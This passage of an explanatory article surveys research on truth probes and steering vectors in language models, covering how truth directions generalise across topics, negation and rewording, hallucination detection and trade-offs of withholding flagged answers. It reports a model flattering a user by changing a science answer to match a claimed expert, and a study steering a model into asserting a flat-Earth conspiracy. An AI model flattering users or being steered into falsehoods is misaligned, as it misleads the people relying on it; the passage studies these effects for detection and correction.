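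They also found a feature that, measured before a chat model began answering a question, predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### New topics, negation and long answers

If there were one truth direction, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on all the others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other tasks.

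| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City locations | The same with "not", layers 4 to 10 | about 0 |
| One-step sums | Simple statements about cities, layer 25 | 0.96 |
| Whether two cities are both in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 0.57 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | The same task | 0.82 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | under 0.65 |

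An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranked every false statement above every true one. In the early layers it was apparently detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A steering vector built too early in the network could therefore make negated statements less accurate.

The failures on counting are harder to fix. The model's activations contained information about whether the five-city counts were right, but the direction from the two-city task captured little of it. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also produced a direction almost at right angles to the original one. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more general directions. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the direction separating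 true from false statements was reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, but was the same for both in the 70B model.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements of five kinds, including definitions, logic and events in fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four but failed on flattery. In the flattery test, the model changed its answer to a science question when a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one, and the probes detected these changes with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

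A probe trained on all the kinds together, including flattery, did well on each. A general direction therefore exists, but a developer needs examples of each kind of falsehood to find it. Post-training seems to make finding it harder. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected flattery with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the assistant.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes also get worse after superficial changes to a statement, such as ordinary rewording. The decline appears across several model families and kinds of probe, even when the model usually answers correctly.

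In a long answer, a detector also has to find the part that is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that score each name or similar item as supported or invented, and tests whether they carry over to medical questions and mathematics. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains the focus on names by noting that a name has clear boundaries, so a probe can score it as the model writes it, while a whole claim may not be checkable until the sentence ends. The same paper reports that nonlinear probes detect inventions better than linear ones, so a single direction probably misses some of the signal.

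Newer and larger models were easier to steer in a study that Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The researchers found directions for 512 concepts and needed fewer than 500 training samples to find a direction. They could not test closed models such as Claude.

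They also used activations to detect untruthful answers. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe of the activations had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for asking the model itself. (F1 is high when a detector has few misses and few false alarms.) On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe helped less, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.89.

### Choosing an answer and supplying one

Steering towards truth can work only if the model learned the correct answer in training. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models, the final activations contained both possible answers. Probes recovered the correct answer 92% to 100% of the time and the incorrect one 79% to 96%, whichever kind of writer the prompt named. They recovered an unrelated answer less than half the time. The writer's reliability seems to determine which answer the model outputs, and steering along a truth direction could do the same.

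Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along truth directions on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions from single topics raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average. At that average, a right answer that was three times as likely as the wrong one would become about 3.15 times as likely, and its share of their combined probability would rise from 75% to 75.9%. The effect was largest when the right answer was already much more likely and close to zero when the wrong answer was more likely. The direction that detected truth across all topics lowered the logarithm by 0.07 on average. It may be a mixture of narrower directions that is useful for detection but that the model doesn't use when it answers.

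A model doesn't need to know the facts to be steered towards falsehood, because almost any false claim will do, whereas a question about someone's birthplace has only one right answer. Beaglehole and colleagues, for example, got a model to claim that a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA conspiracy to hide that the Earth is flat.

For the same reason, detecting a likely error is easier than correcting it. If a player could have been born in any of 100 equally likely cities, naming the right one takes about 6.6 bits of information, while warning that the answer is probably wrong takes one bit. If a fact rarely or never appeared in the training text, the activations may contain enough information for the warning but not for the answer.

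Even a mediocre detector can be useful. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.73 might flag 28 of the 40 wrong answers and 21 of the 60 right ones. If the model withholds the flagged answers, 39 of the remaining 51 are right, or 76%. The user sees fewer mistakes but also loses 21 correct answers, so it would be better to look up the flagged answers than to discard them.

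Detection has the clearest advantage over steering with obscure names and other facts the model never learned. A detector of unfamiliar names would probably miss a popular myth, because the subject of a myth is usually familiar. Steering is more useful for myths, since web text often contains both the myth and its correction. With flattery, the model gave a different answer before the user stated an opinion, so asking the question again without that opinion may recover the first answer without access to the activations.
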